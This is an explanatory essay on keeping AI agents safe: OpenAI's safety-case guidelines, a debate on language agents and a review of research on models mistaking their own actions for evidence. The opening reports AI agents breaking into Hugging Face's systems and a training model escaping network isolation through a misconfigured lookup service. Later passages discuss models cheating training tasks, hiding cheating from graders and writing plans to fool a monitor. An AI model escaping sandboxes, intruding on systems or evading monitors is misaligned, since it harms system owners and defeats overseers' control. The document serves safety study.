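In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and began strengthening several kinds of safeguard together. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that, in OpenAI's approach, alignment training makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, security measures limit what a model can reach, and monitoring detects problems so that people can respond.

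In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document all this before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the document would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

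The guidelines give each safeguard its own tasks:

- For alignment, developers should find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit them.
- For containment, they should attack their own sandboxes with models from the current training run, and close the gaps they find.
- For monitoring, they should aim to catch every known type of misconduct, and pause a run automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.

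In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the journalist 卜 describes the review that follows. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone later discovers a flaw that undermines the argument, such as a new security hole, a prepared plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

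OpenAI combines the safeguards because it doesn't trust any of them alone. In its November account, it concludes from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing by itself cannot contain highly capable models. Another incident supported this on 20 September, when a model in training used a misconfigured name-lookup service to bypass the network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

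The balance between safeguards also changes over a model's life. During training, when developers know least about its behaviour, OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. After deployment, alignment and product controls matter more, because an employee's agent needs access to code and internal systems to be useful. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so an agent working on a company's server would need a separate argument.

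The combined safeguards protect less if they tend to fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three safeguards fails in 10% of dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1% of those situations. If the sandbox and the monitor always fail together, because the same skill at finding software flaws defeats both, all three fail in 1%. Training can also weaken monitoring. A model punished for writing about cheating might stop writing about it but continue to cheat, so under the guidelines, graders do not see the model's reasoning.

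A safety case has to establish that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a list of measures doesn't do that. OpenAI wrote these guidelines about its own work and was still putting them into practice when it published them. They show what the company thinks a developer should do, but provide little evidence of how well those practices work.

The company's leaders have since argued that alignment would not be enough either. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman think even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They propose adjustable limits on how far systems may exceed human abilities. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor a model, since OpenAI finds that more capable models are harder to monitor.

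### A model that does not know it is acting

All of these proposals are meant either to improve how a system judges its actions or to catch its mistakes. In a 2023 essay, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that the language model in an agent may be safer if it does not know that it is acting.

They describe a language agent as a program that stores beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences and repeatedly calls a language model to update them. People can give it a goal in plain words. Earlier systems learned from a numerical reward, and one trained to play a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting targets because that scored more points than finishing the race. A language agent told to win the race should not make this mistake. People can also read its plans. In one illustrative calculation, the chance that people catastrophically lose control of a general AI falls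 from about 10% to 0.05%, or to 1.9% in a more cautious version.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that a very capable model might develop goals of its own and slip them into the plans. They argue that nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent or how the agent works, so it has no incentive to mislead and no information about which answers would steer the agent. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them.

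In an online exchange about the essay, a critic argued that a capable model would work out its situation from the prompt. For example, if the prompt listed several failed attempts at a problem, and these were exactly what the model would have tried first, it could guess that a program was running copies of it in a loop. One of the philosophers answered that the model would also need a plan for manipulating the agent and a hidden way to store that plan. The critic replied that storage might be unnecessary, since each new copy could work out the same plan from a similar prompt.

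Current products have made the first part of this dispute largely moot. The model now gets information the philosophers assumed it would lack, both from the harness's list of tools and from practice in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour in response. A developer could still try to keep a model ignorant by leaving out agent training and disguising each call as an unrelated question, but this would probably make a much weaker agent, and it would be hard to confirm that the model had not guessed.

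The argument about memory still holds in part, because any information that the model needs from earlier runs and cannot work out again must be in the text that the harness supplies. People can inspect that text, although a note that looks harmless can still influence what the next copy does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggested having a weaker model, such as GPT-4, grade each plan for danger and block those that fail. That check doesn't require the acting model to be ignorant, but it becomes less reliable if the model knows about the grader and can write plans to satisfy it.

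The claim about goals in plain language has weakened for a different reason. The philosophers recommended investing in language agents instead of agents trained by reinforcement learning, but developers have combined the two. An employee still gives the agent on the server its task in English, but numerical rewards have shaped how the model carries it out. OpenAI's efforts to remove training tasks that reward cheating address the same problem that the boat in the lagoon illustrated.

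Keeping the model ignorant would also have a drawback that the essay does not mention. If the model treats a request to free disk space as a writing exercise, it has no reason to check who owns a backup or to ask before writing the command to delete it.

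## Does a model mistake its own output for evidence?

A model that treats a request as a writing exercise can also mistake the command it has written for a sign that somebody had checked the directory. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind used a small probability problem to show how even a perfect predictor can make this mistake. They use the term "auto-suggestive delusion" for a model taking its own action as evidence about a hidden fact.

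### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. Researchers record many rounds without noting what the expert knew, and a model learns from the records. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize, $a$ the box that somebody opens, and $o$ the outcome, $+1$ for the prize and $-1$ for the frog.

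While the model only watches, it predicts perfectly well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{P(a=1 \mid \theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a=1 \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

The model therefore predicts the prize with certainty, and it is right every time.

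Now the model has to play, and nobody tells it where the prize is. It draws its action from the same distribution, so it picks a box at random. If the program then feeds that choice back as one more recorded event, the calculation above applies unchanged, and the predicted outcome is

$$P(o=+1 \mid a=1) = \sum_\theta P(o=+1 \mid \theta, a=1)\,P(\theta \mid a=1) = 1.$$

The same holds for box 2. Whichever box the model picks, it assigns probability 1 to finding a prize, but it will find one only half the time.

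To correct the error, the model has to treat its choice as an intervention. An imitator that doesn't know $\theta$ picks box 1 with some probability $q$ that is the same wherever the prize is. Putting $q$ in place of $P(a=1 \mid \theta)$ gives

$$P(\theta=1 \mid do(a=1)) = \frac{q \times \tfrac12}{q \times \tfrac12 + q \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12.$$

The $q$ cancels, so the choice carries no information about the prize. The outcome then follows from the back-door formula, the same average over a confounder that Pearl would apply to the server log:

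$$P(o=+1 \mid do(a=1)) = \sum_\theta P(o=+1 \mid \theta, a=1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

The two predictions differ only in the weights they give the possible arrangements, which are $P(\theta \mid a)$ for conditioning and $P(\theta)$ for intervening. After the box is opened, the model can still learn from what was inside. Ortega and colleagues state the general rule that an agent cannot learn from its own actions, only from their effects.

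The delusion doesn't make the first choice worse, since an uninformed player wins half the time anyway, but it causes damage afterwards. For example, an agent that has just deleted a directory might report that nobody was using it, then delete the scripts that depended on it.

Applying the correction requires knowing what caused what. If someone saw which box the player picked and always hid the prize in it, the choice really would reveal the prize's location. Records of choices and outcomes alone do not show whether the player was in this game or the original one.

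### When the error accumulates

In a longer demonstration, Ortega and colleagues used a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that has a correct model of the machine and the expert, but doesn't know which arm is best, then plays 20 rounds.

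The researchers show three runs with each method. When the imitator conditioned on its past choices, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of those, it chose arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm rarely gave a reward. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more arms early on, and over the last five rounds of each run, it picked the best arm 14 times out of 15 in total. Six short runs only illustrate the pattern, but the probabilities explain it.

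A short calculation shows why. The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is the best arm as when some other arm is (0.6 against 0.1). A pull of arm 3 is only a third as likely to pay nothing when arm 3 is the best (0.25 against 0.75). An imitator that counts its own pull as evidence multiplies the two ratios, so the odds that arm 3 is the best rather than any other given arm double every time it pulls arm 3 and loses. An imitator that treats its pull as an intervention uses only the second ratio, which cuts those odds to a third.

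Conversation has the same structure. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, it agrees that the menu is tacos, and when the customer asks again it goes back to cheeseburgers. Suppose the user opens an exchange with a word $u$, the model adds a word $m$, and the user replies with a word $r$. If $\theta$ stands for whatever the user knows or intends, ordinary conditioning weights each possible $\theta$ by four factors:

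$$P(\theta)\;\times\;P(u \mid \theta)\;\times\;P(m \mid u, \theta)\;\times\;P(r \mid u, m, \theta).$$

The correct version leaves out the third factor, $P(m \mid u, \theta)$, because the model chose that word without access to $\theta$, but it keeps the user's reaction to the word. If the customer says "no, tacos", that reply gives information about the menu even though the assistant's own mention of cheeseburgers doesn't. The dialogue is invented, so it doesn't show how often real assistants behave this way.

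### What the expert would have done

Ortega and colleagues propose to remove the delusion with a method they call counterfactual teaching. The learner and an expert face the same task, but only the expert knows $\theta$. At each step, the learner puts a probability on every action the expert might take, and then draws an action of its own, which is carried out. The expert, looking at the situation the learner has created, reveals what they would have done next. Training penalises the learner according to the probability it gave the expert's action:

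$$\ell = -\log P(\bar a_t \mid a_{1:t-1}, o_{1:t-1}),$$

where $\bar a_t$ is the expert's action and the other symbols record what the learner did and saw. The task's responses get the usual training for prediction, which the paper calls factual teaching.

This works because the learner's past actions were drawn without knowledge of $\theta$ and so are unrelated to it in the training data. A network that fits these data well learns not to treat those actions as evidence about $\theta$. On the shared server, an administrator would watch the agent delete a directory it had not checked, then demonstrate the right next step, such as looking for a backup. The training data would then include many deletions followed by that kind of repair.

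Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. Suppose a recorded expert opens box 1 and the learner opens box 2. The recording doesn't show what would have happened after the learner's choice. The trainer could switch to a recording in which an expert opened box 2, but in that recording the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset with every possible sequence would have this flaw, because the hidden fact, or confounder, influenced which sequences the experts produced. They conclude that demonstrations are not enough in general without assumptions about the confounder, and in 2021 they called the problem open.

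Later methods for particular cases still tend to need interaction. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes several for cases where the expert knows a context hidden from the learner, but they require a demonstrator who can answer during training, a simulator, or both. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example of a related problem, in which wind disturbs a compass and also makes an expert turn. The compass reading predicts the turns without causing them, so a learner that cannot observe the wind may learn to steer by the compass.

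The delusion disappears if the experts used no hidden information, because conditioning and intervening then give the same answer. It is negligible if the observations soon reveal the hidden fact. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues trained a small language model on demonstrations by a standard slot-machine algorithm that chooses arms using only the visible history of pulls and payouts. The model did about as well as the algorithm. Many programming tasks are also close to this case because the expert and the imitator see the same code and error messages, but the imitator usually can't see what the administrator knows about which colleague still needs an old directory.

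### Planning as if a weaker player will finish the job

A predictor can also misjudge who will act next. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this predictor-policy incoherence. The hidden factor here is the policy, the rule a player uses to choose actions. A model trained on many players infers from an early move what kind of player made it, and predicts the later moves accordingly. When the model itself is playing, it will make those later moves, and they may be much better than it predicted.

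Their example is a game of three rounds in which the player plays a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. A player who will reliably play diamonds in the last two rounds should start with a diamond.

Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. One in eight lays down three diamonds and wins. Half start with a heart, and half of those win, which is a quarter of all players. The share of winners who started with a diamond is therefore

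$$P(\diamondsuit \text{ first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/4} = \frac13.$$

To make the model play well, a developer asks it for a winner's moves. It then starts with a diamond only a third of the time, less often than the random players do. The prediction is accurate, because most random players who start with a diamond go on to spoil the sequence. But every winner in the data who started with a diamond played two more, so after a first diamond the model would do the same and be certain to win.

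Retraining on the model's own winning games gradually corrects the mistake. The figures below are calculated from the rules of the game, not experimental. They assume that the model learns the exact proportions among its winning games in each round of retraining.

| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked for a winner's moves | 1/3 | 2/3 |
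| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

From the second row on, starting with a diamond always wins and starting with a heart wins half the time, so each retraining doubles the odds of a diamond. Douglas and colleagues prove more generally that repeating this procedure leads to an optimal policy in a finite game with a single win-or-lose reward at the end. The proof assumes that the original players try every action in every state with nonzero probability. If nobody started with a diamond, the model would have no winning games from which to learn that move.

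An agent clearing a disk could face a similar choice. It might plan to copy old results to another volume, check the copies and then delete the originals. This plan is safe only if the agent carries out every step. If the people in its training data often skipped the check and lost files, the agent might avoid the plan, even though it would have done the check itself. Such caution might help if the agent is careless too.

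### Retraining in two small games

Douglas and colleagues tested both errors on Decision Transformers, small networks that learn to predict a player's moves given a target result. The first game was a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of five switches changed from game to game, while those of the other ten stayed the same. The experts in the training data knew the whole code and always opened the lock on the first try, so after flipping the last switches, the model predicted with too much confidence that the lock would open.

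The researchers let the trained model play, marked its unsuccessful attempts as failures and trained it further on the results. They measured the delusion as the divergence between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance, which fell from 1.386 to 0.177. The share of locks it opened hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so retraining mainly corrected the model's expectations in this case. The expert demonstrations were still valuable, since a model trained only on random play opened 0.05% of the locks.

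The second game was tic-tac-toe. The network learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played to win against a random opponent. With a draw counted as half a point, its average score when moving first was 0.71. Two rounds of training on its own games raised this to 0.83. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it had moved first in all the additional training games.

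The better scores fit the theory, but the researchers' measure of incoherence did not fall steadily. When the model moved first, the measure fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. Douglas and colleagues had noted that the theory guarantees coherence only in the limit of many rounds. The experiment therefore shows that practice improved play, but not whether reduced incoherence was the reason.

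In the padlock game, the environment showed the model whether each attempt had worked. Language models get this kind of feedback when a program runs their code. Feedback from human raters is weaker. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses someone named Maxwell wrote a research paper, then continues as if the guess were correct. A rater who also doesn't know the author may reward the confident answer. Supervised fine-tuning could even make the problem worse if the people who write the demonstrations have information that the model lacks.

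### Signs of the error in language models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) comes closest to testing auto-suggestive delusion directly. The researchers took multiple-choice questions, presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, and asked six open-weight models how likely it was to be correct. The answer appeared, with the same wording, either in the model's earlier turn or in the user's message. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked.

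Correct reasoning about interventions would, if anything, produce the opposite result, since a user might know something the model doesn't. The size of the bias varied a lot. Llama 3.1 70B rated its own answers only 1.5 points higher when it stated its confidence as a percentage, but 11 points higher when the researchers read its confidence from the probability of the word "true".

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that instruction tuning made the models' confidence less accurate. This does not show that instruction tuning caused the models' bias towards their own answers, because the comparison depends on a chat format that base models have not learned. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning examples usually contain correct answers in the assistant's turn. A network trained on them could learn to treat whatever appears there as probably true, which is the same mistake the padlock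 model made.

Seeing an earlier answer also makes a model less likely to revise it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, gave it advice from a fictitious second model, and then asked for a final answer. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed it. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it, even though the model had no new information about the city.

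Kumaran and colleagues found the same bias in GPT-4o and o1-preview. OpenAI had trained o1-preview by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, but this evidently did not remove the bias. The bias can be rational. People trust a sum they worked out carefully an hour ago because the result summarises work they would otherwise have to repeat. A model's earlier answer may summarise useful computation in the same way, although this defence is weak for a one-letter answer given without written reasoning.

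For repeated actions, the closest counterpart to the five-armed machine is an experiment by Schmied and colleagues. They showed Gemma 2 models a history of random choices among ten arms, in which one action was repeated. After many repetitions, the 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. The researchers then trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning on its own reasoning and the actual rewards. This reduced its rate of copying from 70% to 35% when there were at most ten repetitions, but the rate remained high after many repetitions.

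The larger model's result is some evidence against the claim that scale cannot help. But the payouts in the prompt contain information about each arm, and a stronger model may just use that information better, so that its own past choices matter less.

### Reasoning models and planted mistakes

In a long calculation, a model's earlier errors can lead it to make more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one at turn 100. Larger models handled long tasks better, but even those with more than 200 billion parameters still made more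 errors when errors were planted in their history.

This behavior makes sense for a text predictor, because a document full of arithmetic mistakes probably has a careless author. But the same pattern would appear if the errors disrupted the calculation in some other way. The main experiment varied the number of errors in the history but not their apparent author.

Qwen3's thinking models, which had been through reinforcement learning, kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards getting the task right. Or the models may have avoided the error because the software removed their earlier reasoning and they worked out each turn afresh. The second explanation has some support, since the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers and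 deleting the history also helped the non-thinking models. An agent on a server can't avoid the error this way, because it must remember which directories it has already deleted.

Experiments that plant an error inside a single chain of reasoning point in a similar direction. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), such errors substantially lowered the success of every model except DeepSeek's R1, which had learned to reason by reinforcement learning. Smaller models that imitate R1's reasoning were less robust. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that the larger of these imitators were nearly perfect at recognising an irrelevant thought as unhelpful, but recovered poorly when the same thought was inserted into their own reasoning. The difference between R1 and its imitators fits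 the idea that a model needs practice on its own output, but R1's much larger size could also explain it.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur, Stuart Russell and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to correct their own mistakes without reinforcement learning. They inserted artificial mistakes into worked examples and trained models to notice and correct them. Performance did not improve significantly, even on simple tasks, and sometimes a model caught its own error and then repeated it. The researchers attribute much of the failure to differences between the artificial mistakes and those the models make themselves, which helps explain why training on a model's own attempts works better.

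Reasoning models recover from errors more often than ordinary instruction-tuned models on some tasks but not on others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that they recovered from detected failures two to three times as often on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a planted error led to a wrong final answer in 27.8% of cases. The models explicitly corrected the error in 26.9% and reached the right answer without mentioning it in the remaining 45.3%.

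An unsupported claim can also shift an agent's preference between actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted a sentence into an agent's reasoning claiming that its second-choice action was correct, and the agent's preference moved towards that action. A neutral sentence of similar form did not account for the shift. The effect was weaker late in the reasoning.

In most of these tests, the model could have found the mistake by checking the problem it was given, whereas auto-suggestive delusion in the strict sense requires a fact that the model cannot see. None of the experiments measures predictor-policy incoherence in a large language model, so the only evidence that post-training removes it is still the proof and the tic-tac-toe games.

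### Changing who gave the command

To isolate the delusion, a test would have to keep the command the same and change only its source. The invented server from the discussion of Pearl would work because the right answers are known. Half of its directories are in use, but only 5% of those that the administrators delete. A tester would describe the server to a model and then show it a delete command from an administrator who had checked whether the directory was in use, from a coin toss, or from the model itself. When the command came from the model, the model would have to pick the directory using a random number, so that its choice could not reflect a clue in the prompt.

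Before any result comes back, a model that reasons correctly should assign a 5% chance that the directory is in use for the administrator's command and 50% for the other two. A model with the delusion would assign 5% for its own command as well. The administrator's case is a necessary control because a model that always answered 50% would seem free of the delusion, even if it had only failed to learn anything from other people's actions.

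To test for incoherence, the tester would instead ask the model to predict how often it will succeed after a first move that pays off only if the later moves are good. The tester would then have the model play on from that move many times. If its forecast matched the success rate of the people in its training data rather than its own, it would be planning as if those people were going to make the later moves.

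Running both tests on successive versions of an open model such as Olmo 3 would show which stage of training changes the results. The scenarios should include kinds of hidden facts that the reinforcement learning never covered, such as what a colleague needs. If reinforcement learning reduced the errors only on tasks like those in training, developers would have to find and correct them one environment at a time.

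## Can a strategy for acting be learned by reading?

If a model had learned a general way to find out how an unfamiliar environment works, developers would not have to correct its errors one environment at a time. People do this by experimenting, and they write about experimentation at length. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a learner could acquire this method passively, from records of what others did. The paper compares this to reading a textbook about past experiments and then successfully running new ones.

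### Experiment first, then use the result

Their argument separates facts about a system from a procedure for discovering them. Records of other systems cannot reveal what causes what in a new one, but they may show a procedure that works on any system of the same kind. Suppose an expert faces $n$ variables, sets each in turn to see what changes, and then uses the results to pursue a goal:

$$\underbrace{do(X_1=x_1),\ \dots,\ do(X_n=x_n)}_{\text{find out what affects what}},\quad \underbrace{do(X_i=x)}_{\text{pursue the goal}}$$

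The first part of the strategy is the same every time, so an imitator can learn it easily. An imitator that can act on the new system will finish this part with the same results as the expert would. The last step differs from system to system, but it depends only on those results, so an imitator can in principle learn it too. On the shared server, an agent with this strategy might rename a directory, wait to see whether any job fails, and delete the directory only if none does.

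To test the argument, Lampinen and colleagues simulated systems of five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects) and new strengths for the arrows. The player had five exploratory moves, each of which set one variable to 4 or −4, and saw every value before and after each move. The program then named a variable to maximise. An expert explored all five variables and then chose the best move, and a network learned only to predict the expert's moves.

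The training graphs covered 1,277 structures, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. In the test, the network had to maximise E, which depended mainly on D or on a path through D. It earned close to the best possible reward. Simple rules, such as repeating the exploratory move that had produced the highest value of E, could also earn some reward. But the network's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched this rule, a second rule based on changes in E, or two rules based on correlations.

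Learning from records did not remove the need to experiment. Performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced the exploratory moves with plain observation of the system in both training and testing. The network also needed varied records. It generalised less well with 428 training structures and poorly with 195. This may help explain an earlier failure that *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes, in which networks trained by imitation learned the causal structures in their training data but could not handle new ones.

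A second version had ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode. A cue marked the relevant five, and the expert tested only those. The researchers left some sets of five out of the training data. The network learned to test each relevant variable once and ignore the rest, even on these new sets. An agent on a server gets no such cue and would have to work out which directories, jobs and colleagues matter. Its experiments could also do harm, unlike those in the simulation.

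### Explanations and confounded causes

The next tasks were harder because the network received only an image of a room with objects in it. Each object had a colour, a shape and a texture. In each episode, the player earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these features, without being told which feature mattered. During three practice trials it could use a magic wand, for example to change one object's colour. If picking that object then brought a reward, colour was the feature that mattered. In the last trial the player had no wand, and each object was unique in a different feature.

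During training, the network also had to predict a sentence explaining each result, for example, that the hidden feature was shape and the chosen object was the only square one. It then succeeded with new combinations of features and with starting layouts harder than any in training. Without the explanations, it had much more trouble learning these tasks.

Explanations had a more striking effect in a version without experiments. There, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards fitted three rules equally well. The researchers then tested the networks on objects that were each unique in only one way. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape tended to choose the uniquely shaped object, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture tended to choose the one with the unique texture.

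The networks could not have learned which rule to follow from more rewards of the same kind. Pearl had argued that a system confined to its data lacks any reference to the world outside, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations might provide one. But a network trained on mistaken explanations would presumably learn the mistake, since the researchers could get the networks to learn whichever rule the explanations described. If administrators routinely blamed the wrong job for filling the disk, a model trained on their notes would learn to do the same.

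### Four worked examples for Chinchilla

The networks in these experiments were small and built for the task. To test whether a language model could do something similar, the researchers turned the odd-one-out game into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters and no fine-tuning.

An episode might begin with three identical objects, all white, square and striped. Chinchilla chose an object and a feature to change, and the program reported whether the altered object brought a reward. After three such trials, Chinchilla had to choose among three objects, each unique in one feature. For every choice, the program took the option to which Chinchilla gave the highest probability.

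The prompt contained four complete games as worked examples, in which the rewarded feature was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla then played a fifth game, in which the rewarded feature was the third, texture. The researchers repeated the test with each feature held out in turn. Some prompts also included an explanation after every trial and a line of reasoning before the final choice. With these prompts, Chinchilla wrote its own explanations and reasoning as it played.

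Chinchilla generalised to the held-out feature when the examples included both explanations and reasoning. Without either, it had some success on the two familiar features but did not generalise to the third. Either one alone helped, but results were most reliable with both. When the researchers added an unexpected fourth object to the final trial, Chinchilla did somewhat worse but still far better than the 25% expected by chance.

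The result shows more about how well Chinchilla uses evidence than about how well it decides what to test. The example games always tested colour, then shape, then texture, so Chinchilla could copy the order, but it had to draw the conclusion itself. Changing the held-out feature had never brought a reward in the examples, and Chinchilla had to recognise that this feature now mattered and find the object that was unique in it. In another version, the expert in the examples stopped experimenting once it had found the rewarded feature. Chinchilla then did noticeably worse, and drastically worse when texture was held out, because none of those examples ever tested texture.

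The researchers also selected the prompt for each condition by sampling ten sets of examples, trying them on 20 games with the two familiar features, and keeping the best set. This selection did not reveal the answer for the held-out feature, but a typical prompt might work less well. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs were small and had no feedback loops, that few experiments were possible, and that the training data came from experts who intervened. They also expect models that learn from their own actions to develop more robust strategies.

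### Why demonstrations were enough here

These results do not conflict with the proof by Ortega and colleagues that expert demonstrations are not always enough to learn a strategy, because that proof concerns experts who act on a fact hidden from the learner. In the five-variable game, the expert's exploratory moves did not depend on the graph, and its final move followed from results that the learner could also see.

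Whether a model can learn a strategy by reading depends on how much of the information experts relied on is in the record. Suppose an administrator lists a directory's open files, finds none and deletes the directory. If the log contains the check and its result, a model can learn to check first. If the administrator instead relied on a conversation at lunch, the log contains only the deletion. A written explanation, such as "Maria said she was finished with these", would supply the missing reason and suggest asking Maria, a strategy that the commands alone don't show.

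### How well agents experimented in 2025 and 2026

Newer models can solve small causal puzzles without worked examples. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults and six language models a machine and four objects, two of which could switch it on. Under one rule, either object was enough, and under the other, both had to be present. GPT-5 identified the objects and the rule in all 24 trials of the first kind and 22 of 24 of the second. Adults who chose their own tests scored 48 of 51 and 34 of 51. The weakest model, DeepSeek's chat model, scored 11 and 1.

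Samiei and colleagues conclude that the models lag behind the best human explorers when both objects are needed. But they defined the best explorers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. The gap in efficiency was modest: GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests in its successful trials of this kind, and the selected people averaged 8.5.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model learns as much from someone else's experiments on a system as from its own. GPT-4o had to work out hidden programs, artificial languages and equations from examples of their inputs and outputs. It did better when it could choose inputs to test than when the researchers gave it the same data without letting it choose. In the second case, it also lacked the written analysis that had accompanied the choices, which may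 account for some of the difference.

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed results when agents had to predict the resonance frequency of a simulated crystal and recover the causal graph behind it. On graphs with four variables, giving GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of experiments in place of its own raised its correct predictions from 48% to 90%, but the graphs it proposed became less accurate. Agents also tended to stop early, leaving about half of their experiments unused, and failed runs often ended with a theory that contradicted data the agent had already collected. Making GPT-5-mini check its theory against the data before answering raised its success from 48% to 60%.

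Choosing what to hold fixed is a harder part of experimentation. Suppose raising X by one unit raises M by two units, and each unit of M raises Y by three. An experimenter who raises X by one unit without holding M fixed will see Y rise by six and may conclude that X acts on Y directly. Changing X while holding M fixed would show that it doesn't. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make such controlled comparisons. The agents had to find the direct causes of an outcome on a limited budget, and the variables had random names so memorised facts could not help.

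Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when it was given data from controlled comparisons. It hardly ever made such comparisons on its own, and made none in 15 trials even when researchers showed it the graph and asked only for the strengths of the effects. A budget 125 times larger raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly because it tested more variables, not because it tested them properly. A simple textbook statistical procedure, which tests each variable with the others held fixed, found the right causes in 299 of 300 trials at the default budget.

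Web text often describes controlled experiments, so a lack of reading is unlikely to explain why some models don't run them. These models could probably describe the method but seem not to apply it. When Liu and colleagues put a five-step procedure in the prompt, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode and found the exact set of causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without the procedure and found the exact set every time.

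GPT-6 Astra had far more trouble with a task closer to an engineer's work. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. Agents had 15 experiments to choose among about 25 controls and recommend a repair. The controls had realistic names, but *ACED* assigned their causal roles at random, which made background knowledge unreliable. The figures below are percentages of 54 systems in each model's first run.

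| Model in Chen and colleagues | Tested a true cause on its own | Tried a repair that works | Recommended a repair that works | Also explained the cause correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

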